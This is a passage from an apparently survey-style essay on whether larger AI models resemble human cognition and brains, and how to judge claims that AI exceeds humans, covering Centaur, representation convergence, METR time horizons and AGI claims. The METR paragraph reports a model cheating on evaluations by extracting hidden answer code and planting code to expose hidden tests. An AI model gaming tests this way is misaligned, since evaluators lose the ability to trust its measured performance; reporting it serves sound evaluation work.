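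The two sets of results are therefore compatible. As models grow, they understand questions better, which brings their answers closer to people's. If people usually answer correctly, resemblance can keep rising with accuracy. If people often go wrong, resemblance rises until the model understands the question well enough to make the same mistake, then falls when the model stops making it. If there is no correct answer, as in many of CogGym's experiments, resemblance can keep rising with ability, but it won't necessarily do so.

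In one experiment, a program produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35, and people judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Only 18% of the 11 participants said yes. Gemini, Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run because all the numbers are odd, while people also considered rules such as "numbers in the teens and thirties". Neither answer is a mistake, and a more capable model could still use the simpler rule.

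### Training a model on human choices

Developers can also train models specifically to resemble people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, created Centaur by further training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They kept the original parameters fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which they adjusted only to predict people's responses.

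The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whose data they had held back from training. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to these people's actual choices was about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. In a game where treasure hunters travelled by magic carpet instead of the spaceship in the training data, Centaur's figure was 60% and Llama's was 53%. On logical reasoning, which the team had kept out of the training data, Centaur's was 19% and Llama's was 15%.

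Centaur also resembled people in what it did poorly. In one study, participants had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy but the artificial player's with only 35%, and the people in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial player. Size seems to have helped, since a smaller version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama did well on experiments like those in its training but was less reliable on new ones.

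Critics doubt that these predictions reveal much about the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on its way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about a two-step decision task, in which Centaur reproduces the mix of strategies that people use, including the poorer ones, but has no explicit mechanism for the planning that some people do. This objection matters a great deal to anyone who wants a theory of thought, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that Centaur chooses and errs as people do.

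That narrower claim depends on how models handle new situations. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 30 moral scenarios in which changing a few words changed the meaning a lot. People strongly condemned cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" (average rating −2.94) but were mildly positive about doing it "to shave him" (+0.48). GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same, at −3.90 and −3.82. Schröder and colleagues report that Centaur also departed from people's ratings on the reworded scenarios. They expect this of any language model, because they think such models generalise to text that looks similar rather than to situations that mean something similar. The GPT-4o-mini result supports that view for one small model, but can't by itself show that larger models would fail in the same way.

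CogGym tests Centaur more broadly, on experiments it wasn't trained on. Centaur scored 0.42 on text, below the 0.48 of the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Learning to predict choices in one collection of experiments apparently didn't make the model's everyday judgements more human-like. But unlike Centaur, the ordinary version had been trained to follow instructions, so Centaur may have lost points for failing to do what the prompt asked.

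## Whether larger models come to represent the world as people do

A model could predict people's choices perfectly and still work quite differently inside, because two systems can give the same answer after encoding the question differently. Similar encodings can also lead to different answers. Researchers therefore compare the internal activity of models with that of brains. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers represents the word as a list of numbers, often thousands long. A brain scanner also produces a list of numbers for a person, measuring activity at many places in the brain.

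### How to compare a model with a brain

Nobody can compare the two lists number by number. They have different lengths, and the 500th number in a model doesn't correspond to any particular place in a brain. Researchers can compare distances instead. They measure how far apart the lists for different items are in the model, do the same for the brain, and check whether the two sets of distances follow the same pattern. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. Here is an invented example with three items:

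| | Brain | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from dog to wolf | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Distance from dog to car | 8 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Distance from wolf to car | 9 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Correlation with the brain's distances | | 1.00 | 0.92 | −0.52 |
| Items with the same nearest neighbour as in the brain | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Model A's distances are all twice the brain's, so the pattern is identical. Model C puts the dog closer to the car than to the wolf. In Model B, each item has the same nearest neighbour as in the brain, but the car is hardly further from the dog than the wolf is. Model B therefore gets a perfect score on a measure that only counts shared neighbours, but not on one that uses all the distances.

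The other common method uses regression. People read or listen to a text in a scanner, and the model processes the same text. Researchers then fit a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's numbers, and test it on passages they held back. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the model's brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies that used fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and 22 of them used regression. Regression is a looser test than comparing distances, because the formula can rely on a few useful numbers and ignore thousands of others. A model may therefore predict brain activity well even if most of what it encodes has no counterpart in the brain.

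### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known argument that scale makes representations more alike. It proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

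Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger models should converge on similar representations. A representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy more conditions than one that works for a few, so fewer such representations exist. If one representation is the best, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and the team expects this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large networks from each finding a different complicated solution.

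They also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world. One common training method teaches a network to tell whether two observations occurred close together or at unrelated times. In the best solution, the similarity between two items equals their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%, their PMI is ln(0.005/0.0001), or about 3.9. The PMI of unrelated events is 0. Suppose that every kind of event always produces its own distinct picture and sentence. Any two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text learn the same similarities.

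Real pictures and sentences don't always contain the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They expect models to converge only to the extent that the models' data contain the same information.

Part of their evidence is that, among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also represented pictures more similarly. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each of 1,024 items, they counted how many of its 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models, but even the best pairs shared only about 1.6 neighbours out of 10. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 by chance, so the resemblance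 is real but weak. More detailed captions raised the agreement, so missing information probably accounts for some of the gap.

### Objections to the evidence

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity measures give higher scores to wider networks, whose layers produce longer lists of numbers, even when the representations are unrelated. They also found that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which makes deeper networks more likely to score high by chance.

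To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. On a measure that uses the overall pattern of distances, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure that counts shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models thus agree more with vision models about which items are close to each other, but there is only weak evidence that they agree more about how far apart the items are. They are like Model B in the example. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

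Agreement about neighbours also depends on how many items there are to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the set from 1,024 items to millions, and agreement between vision and language models on the few nearest neighbours fell, while agreement between models of the same kind held steady. Among a thousand pictures, the closest match to a spaniel may be the only other dog, which a language model can easily pick too, but among millions it is one particular spaniel out of thousands. The two kinds of model still agreed when the nearest 1% of the set counted as neighbours, so they seem to share broad categories more than fine distinctions. The study also found that agreement stopped rising for the strongest language models.

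A more basic worry is that models agree because they learned from the same data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which supports convergence, acknowledges that today's large models can't have completely independent training data. It reports that similarity was near zero between untrained networks, so their design alone didn't produce the similarity found after training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for language models. Untrained ones scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity and trained ones only 0.612, so training seemed to make them less similar. However, Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates this measure, so the 0.864 may be partly an artefact.

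Experiments that control the training data give clearer evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained networks of the same design on altered versions of a text. One version swapped the numbers around, which kept the patterns among them but broke their links to the surrounding words. In networks trained on that version, a score for how well a number's last digit could be read from the network's activity fell from 85.4 to 28.8. The networks had evidently learned much of this structure from the words around the numbers. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks trained on several tasks in the same artificial world developed similar representations even when they had no tasks in common. This partly supports the first of Huh and colleagues' reasons.

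Critics conclude that models may be converging on the statistics of text rather than on the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough map of geography and social relations. Finding such a map inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network worked it out. But Huh and colleagues' theory is also about what occurs together, so the disagreement is over whether things occur together in text as they do in the world. Often they don't. For example, people are more likely to mention a banana's color when it is green than when it is yellow.

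*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained networks on speech directed at children, along with descriptions of the surroundings. At first, the networks linked words to surroundings according to how often the two occurred together, but their later progress no longer followed those counts.

### From agreement among models to agreement with people

Even perfect agreement among models wouldn't show that they resemble people. Nearly all leading language models share a basic design and learn from overlapping text, so they could converge on a representation that suits such systems but not brains. López-Cardona and colleagues reason that if models converge on the structure of the world, and brains represent that same structure, then models should also converge on brains. The second condition is uncertain. Brains may leave out much of the world's structure and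 exaggerate other parts, because evolution shaped them for the needs of one kind of animal.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes the Universal Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the features many networks share are also the ones that best match human brain activity, while features peculiar to one network match it less. If this is right, agreement among models is a guide to agreement with people. Colour offers some support. Language models trained only on text represent the distances between colours much as people perceive them, and Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which this likeness grew with model size. Huh and colleagues also found roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs. However, colour is a favourable case, since it has only a few dimensions and people write about it often.

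Huh and colleagues also mention that models may become more human-like because developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Predicting brain activity

Many studies find that larger language models predict brain activity better. A review by López-Cardona and colleagues cites a study by Richard Antonello and colleagues in which prediction improved with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size brought roughly the same gain. Two later studies also found that larger models predicted better.

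But larger models also give the regression more numbers to work with. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested whether this explains the gain, using two sets of brain scans and three sets of reading times. Among 25 ordinary models, whose vectors had between 768 and 9,216 numbers, larger models predicted better on three of the five datasets.

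They then compared trained models with untrained copies, whose connections still had their random starting values. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, but it mixes information about the current and earlier words in thousands of random ways, and the regression can pick out the mixtures that happen to predict the human data. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained networks predicted the human data better at every depth tested. To find what training had added, Lin and colleagues subtracted the untrained network's score from the trained one's. The difference shrank significantly with size in 14 of 20 tests (five datasets, each at four depths) and also shrank in the other six, but not significantly. On both sets of brain scans and one set of reading times, the difference fell to zero in the larger models.

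This is strong evidence that a rising brain score alone doesn't show growing human-likeness. It is weaker evidence that larger models become less human-like, because the comparison used only one family of models, with up to 12 billion parameters. Subtracting scores is also a severe test when trained and untrained networks capture some of the same information. Lin and colleagues checked whether the trained models had run out of room to improve, and mostly they had not. In another study they cite, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model and found no trend with size. The studies with the best controls don't support convergence with scale, although the review by López-Cardona and colleagues concludes that the evidence favours it.

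### Shared meaning between a speaker and listeners

A brain score can also hide differences in how meanings are organised. For *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (June 2026) used MEG, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to record one speaker telling eight stories and then 22 people listening to them. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten aspects of meaning, such as space, emotion and animacy (how far a word suggests a living thing). The study therefore compares the models' ratings with people's, using brain activity as the standard of comparison, and doesn't examine the models' internal activity.

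The researchers estimated how the speaker's brain responded to each aspect of meaning, then used those responses to predict the listeners' brain activity. The models' ratings predicted that activity about as well as the human ratings did. But the aspects of meaning were related to one another differently for the models than for people, and a classifier could distinguish the patterns of brain activity based on human ratings from those based on each model's ratings.

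Later models in the series from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 generally came closer to people. Hong and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the variation that human ratings explained by the variation that human and model ratings explained together. If human ratings explain 9 units and adding a model's ratings raises this to 10, the overlap is 0.9. A model's place in the series accounted for 39% of the variation in overlap. Overlap rose for eight of the ten aspects but showed no clear trend for emotion or causality. Animacy, which is closely tied to agency, showed the largest difference between people and models in how the aspects were organised, although its overlap rose.

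These trends are weak evidence about the effect of model size. Hong and colleagues had to rank the five models using outside estimates of their size, and they warn that the ranking is a proxy for general capability. DeepSeek-v3, which they ranked second smallest, had one of the two highest overlaps. All the results also depend on data from one speaker's brain.

### The reading-time reversal

Reading times provide another test of human-likeness. People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it, and a language model's probabilities give a measure of how unexpected it is, called surprisal:

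surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. Researchers first predict how long people spend reading each word from simple facts such as its length and how common it is. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. A larger improvement means the model's expectations are more like a reader's.

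When language models were small, better ones generally predicted human reading times better. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that this trend had reversed, and surprisal from larger models predicted reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones. Later work traced much of this to rare words. A large model is trained on so much text that it can often predict an uncommon name or technical term, so its surprisal is low at a word where a human reader slows down.

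Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argued in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that researchers had been looking at the wrong part of the model. A model forms its prediction layer by layer, and earlier studies had used only the final layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues computed word probabilities from every layer by skipping the layers after it and applying the model's last step, which turns activity into word probabilities. They did this for 21 models, the largest with 66 billion parameters, on 15 sets of human data.

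The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction, averaged over all the models (log-likelihood per word, multiplied by 1,000). In the maze task, readers choose which of two words continues a sentence.

| Human data | Layers 20–40% of the way through | Last 20% of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze time, newspaper articles | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| Reading word by word, stories | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, stories | 4.3 | 31.8 |

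Inner layers fitted ordinary reading much better than the last layers did. At each model's best layer, larger models matched people as well as smaller ones or better. Early layers use distant context less, which may resemble the limits of a reader's memory. Later layers were a better fit for the maze task, which seems to require more use of context.

Choosing the best layer raises the same problem that Gröger and colleagues identified, because a model with 64 layers has more chances of a good fit than one with 6. Kuribayashi and colleagues partly address this by showing that many inner layers, often around 80% of them, beat the best score from any final layer in the same family. Larger models still did worse on the maze task with stories and in several of the 13 languages in a further test.

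This result is a reason not to judge a model's likeness to people from its outputs alone. Training pushes the final layer to predict text as accurately as possible, even where people can't, so a model's earlier layers may be human-like while its later ones go beyond that. Kuribayashi and colleagues describe smaller, more human-like models as "nested" within larger ones. This doesn't make the whole system human-like, because its users get the final layer's predictions, which are also what tests of its answers, such as CogGym, measure.

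A similar internal structure also does not prove that two systems work in the same way. In *Convergent Evolution*, networks trained on altered text had the same repeating patterns in their representations of numbers as ordinary networks, but researchers could read a number's last digit from their activity much less reliably. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. To show that a model and a brain share a mechanism, researchers would also need to change the structure in the model and check that its behaviour changes as a person's would.

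### Different ways of learning

Models also learn from far more language than people do. In work described by López-Cardona and colleagues, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues treated 100 million words as a realistic amount for a developing child. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as much. Yet Hosseini's team found that models trained on 100 million words already predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions, and that getting better at predicting text beyond that point didn't improve those predictions. Lin and colleagues also found that the benefit of training levelled off early. The extra text makes models far more capable, but on these measures it makes them only slightly more like people.

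A child also sees, touches and moves things while learning the words for them. Huh and colleagues compare a language model to the person in an old philosophical puzzle about whether someone born blind, who knew a cube by touch, could recognise it by sight on first gaining vision. Studies of blind children who gained sight suggest that they can learn to do so quickly. By analogy, a model trained on text might adapt quickly to pictures if it already represents the right structure. Hong and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on images as well as text had more human-like concepts of objects. The kind of data a model learns from may therefore matter more here than the amount.

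Social life is harder to capture in training data. Children learn words from people who respond to them, and much of their task is working out who wants what and why. Models learn mainly from records of other people's conversations, though reinforcement learning from human ratings adds a limited kind of response. Hong and colleagues suggest this is why models differed from people most on animacy, emotion and social meaning. They add that people learn about emotion partly from their own bodies. A model can read many descriptions of fear but can't connect them to the experience of a racing heart.

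## What it would take to exceed humans across general dimensions

A system doesn't have to resemble people to outperform them. Testing the claim that AI exceeds humans in general first requires deciding whether to compare it with typical adults, experts, the best in the world or a large organised group. It also requires deciding whether the AI must lead on every ability, on most of them, or only on a weighted average.

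Suppose researchers rate five abilities on a scale where experts score 100, and an AI scores 160, 150, 140, 120 and 60. Its plain average is 126 and its weakest ability is 60. Here is how it compares with experts and with two other groups, whose levels are also invented:

| Compared with | Their level on each ability | Abilities on which the AI leads | Is the AI's average higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
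| Typical adults | 50 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Experts | 100 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| The best in the world | 145 | 2 of 5 | No |

The weights matter too. Let w be the weakest ability's share of the total weight, and let the other four abilities, which average 142.5, divide the rest equally. The AI's overall score is then

142.5 × (1 − w) + 60 × w = 142.5 − 82.5w

This equals 100 when w is 42.5/82.5, or about 0.515, so the AI loses its lead over the experts once its weakest ability carries just over half the weight. Some jobs give one ability that much weight. Surgery, for example, requires steady hands, however much the surgeon knows about anatomy.

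The "expert" in this example is five different people, one for each ability, since someone who scores 100 in mathematics may score only 50 in the other four and average 60. An AI that scored 90 in all five would lose to each expert in that expert's own field but have a far higher average than any of them.

### Definitions of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest but doesn't specify which humans the system has to exceed. His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect far superior to the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they aren't intellects and they do worse than one brain in many fields. For instance,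 nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists and philosophers publish short pieces, has a stricter definition. It requires the system to vastly outperform the best brains in *every* significant cognitive domain, so one important gap would disqualify it.

Genewein and colleagues instead compare the system with organised groups. In their account, a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it does so on virtually all tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time. For a group of 20,000, the system would have to achieve more in one year than the group does in 200,000 person-years. A system could therefore outperform the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at fiction, as Bostrom's 1998 definition requires, and still fall well short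 of this standard.

The human group may use only the technology of 2010. Without that limit, people could in theory match a superintelligence on any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also consider a higher standard, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people no longer improves its results. They decided against it partly because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete, when the system would still need people to direct it towards results they find useful.

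Nobody can afford to run such a contest, but famous unsolved problems are a rough substitute, since whole fields have worked on them for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof is correct, an AI has beaten a research field on one of its hardest questions. That would still be a single result in mathematics, and both definitions require superiority in virtually every domain.

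### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Kelly expects generalists to lose to specialists. He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

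*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, uses baseball to show that this conclusion doesn't follow. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit and judge pitches. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these, and so is a better player however the skills are weighted. In the same way, one system can be more intelligent than another by leading on every dimension. Kelly's point about specialists doesn't rule this out, because a general system could lose to specialised programs in every field and still beat people in all of them.

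The reply refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but leading on every ability is a very demanding standard, and it gets harder to meet as researchers divide abilities more finely. If a system has a 99% chance of leading on each ability, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of leading on all of 5 abilities, a 37% chance with 100 and about a 0.004% chance with 1,000. Definitions that use "virtually all" or "practically every" avoid this problem, but they don't specify how many exceptions are allowed. A reader commenting on the post also points out that people know which skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has a complete list for intelligence.

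If neither humans nor AI lead on every dimension, comparing their overall intelligence requires weighting the dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any choice of weights is arbitrary, because for every formula for overall intelligence, another that is about equally plausible gives a very different answer. They accept that general intelligence exists, in roughly Legg and Hutter's sense, but deny that it forms a single scale. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", performing at superhuman and subhuman levels, sometimes within the same domain. On this view, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

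This is a good argument against precise overall scores, but some comparisons come out the same under every reasonable set of weights. The AI in the example stays ahead of the experts whenever its weakest ability has less than a third of the weight, however the rest is divided among the other four. Even if all the rest went to the ability rated 120, the AI would score above 100. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

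### The capability profile in late 2026

The best available evidence on leading systems comes from several kinds of test. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) collects OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-6 Astra, including those on research-level mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) and on operating computer programs (OSWorld 2.0). *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) compares AI with debate champions and professional fundraisers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tests agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished papers, whose authors judged the results. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often AI agents finish OpenAI researchers' tasks without help.

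| Area | Result | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Probably better than any one mathematician |
| Persuasion | AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations | Better than experts |
| Computer use | Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Unclear |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | Agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight | Worse than OpenAI's researchers |
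| Open-ended AI research | Agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results | Worse than experts |
| Varied physical work | No direct test of Astra | Probably much worse than typical adults |

Only the persuasion study compared AI with people on the same task. The judgement about mathematics is based on the range of the FrontierMath problems, which come from so many specialised fields that few mathematicians could solve most of them. Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't show that it has reached human level. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original 2024 OSWorld, which is almost the same as Astra's score, but version 2.0 has different tasks.

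Performance is also uneven within each area. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that required writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports that they managed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis, but struggled with research judgement and planning experiments. Some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and because the company sells such agents, it has little reason to understate their success.

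Physical work is the hardest area to assess. One proposed test of general intelligence, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Astra has no body, and robots still seem far behind people at varied physical tasks. Driving is an exception. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published research in which its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

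However, a Waymo car can't do research mathematics. The table's results also come from several systems, so they show what AI can do as a class, and no single system has necessarily achieved them all. AGI Society makes the same point about the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI credits to an unreleased model more capable than Astra. OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check the proof. Kelly's remark about machines applies here too. To exceed humans across general dimensions, one system would have to combine these strengths.

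### How long a task an AI can finish

A test score doesn't show whether a system can complete a long piece of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish each one in minutes.

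METR gives the agent more than a hundred software tasks of known length and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is 1/2), and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^k equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k).

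The gap between the two horizons is large. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, reported METR's 2025 results for GPT-5 as a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. These figures imply that k is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 90% reliability on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% on tasks of about half a minute. The 99% figure is a long extrapolation, but it shows why a person who can't check the work should care more about the 80% horizon, or a stricter one.

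The result also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. METR notes that most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so those intervals were very wide.

By May 2026, even the new set was too easy to measure the best models reliably. To estimate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails. If the model completes nearly every task in the set, the estimate depends on the few longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

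Cheating made the measurement even less certain. METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depends heavily on whether METR counts such attempts as successes or failures, or leaves them out.

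In November, METR extended the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year.

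The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's results greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares them with OpenAI's internal figures and finds a growing gap. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, even though such tasks are short compared with a working week of about 40 hours. He thinks the gap exists because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, while real research is messier.

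He is probably right about the cause, but the two sets of figures measure different things. A task at OpenAI may depend on a huge private codebase and unwritten goals, so a skilled outsider would struggle with it too. A time horizon therefore depends on the kind of task as well as the system. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to whether AI exceeds human experts at their jobs, and they have risen quickly, from 13% to 35% in seven months for tasks of four to eight hours.

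### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard, but it may not be very hard in itself.

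The paradox fits the two ends of the profile, research mathematics and housework, but not the middle. People have been influencing one another for far longer than they have done mathematics, so persuasion should be difficult for machines, yet AI does it better than experts. Designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments are recent, abstract skills, so they should be easy for machines, but AI is weak at both.

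Training methods explain some of these cases better. Automatic checking probably helped models improve at mathematics and coding, but it can't be used to choose a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. The supply of data also matters. The internet contains an enormous amount of text in which people try to persuade one another, but few records of how much pressure to apply when picking up an egg. Moravec's account implies that physical skills will be hard for machines for a long time, but if the main problem is missing data, robots could improve quickly once enough of them are collecting it.

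The paradox may also look more regular than it is because people tend to notice only surprising cases. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but people rarely cite either as evidence about the paradox.

### Whether human-level AI has already arrived

Soon after Astra's release in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society, a research organisation, points out that neither gave a definition or a test. It checked Astra against a long list of proposed tests and found that none is generally accepted. Nobody has tested Astra directly on some of these tests, such as Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, so for those the comparison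 relies on earlier GPT models.

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues had already made a more careful case in *Nature* in early 2026 that language models have human-level general intelligence by any reasonable standard. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, resemblance to people or superhuman performance, since no individual person would qualify if it did. This is a sound objection to critics who treat each odd mistake as proof that a model isn't intelligent, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree on that point. The argument is less convincing about gaps that almost no person has. A typical adult can learn a new job over several months and remember it, but the models can't learn in this lasting way, which would be a serious disability in a human employee.

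Part of the dispute is over what "AGI" means. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, like Morris and colleagues, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. He dates AGI to the first large language models, which were general although they could barely write. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence means efficient learning. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, says Astra only does what he could do himself, but faster.

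Brockman's own company, OpenAI, defines AGI in its charter by economically valuable work. His claim is hardest to defend under that definition, because OpenAI's agents still need help with most of its researchers' longer tasks. AI research may be harder than most jobs, so Astra could do better in other jobs, but the charter's definition also covers a lot of physical work.

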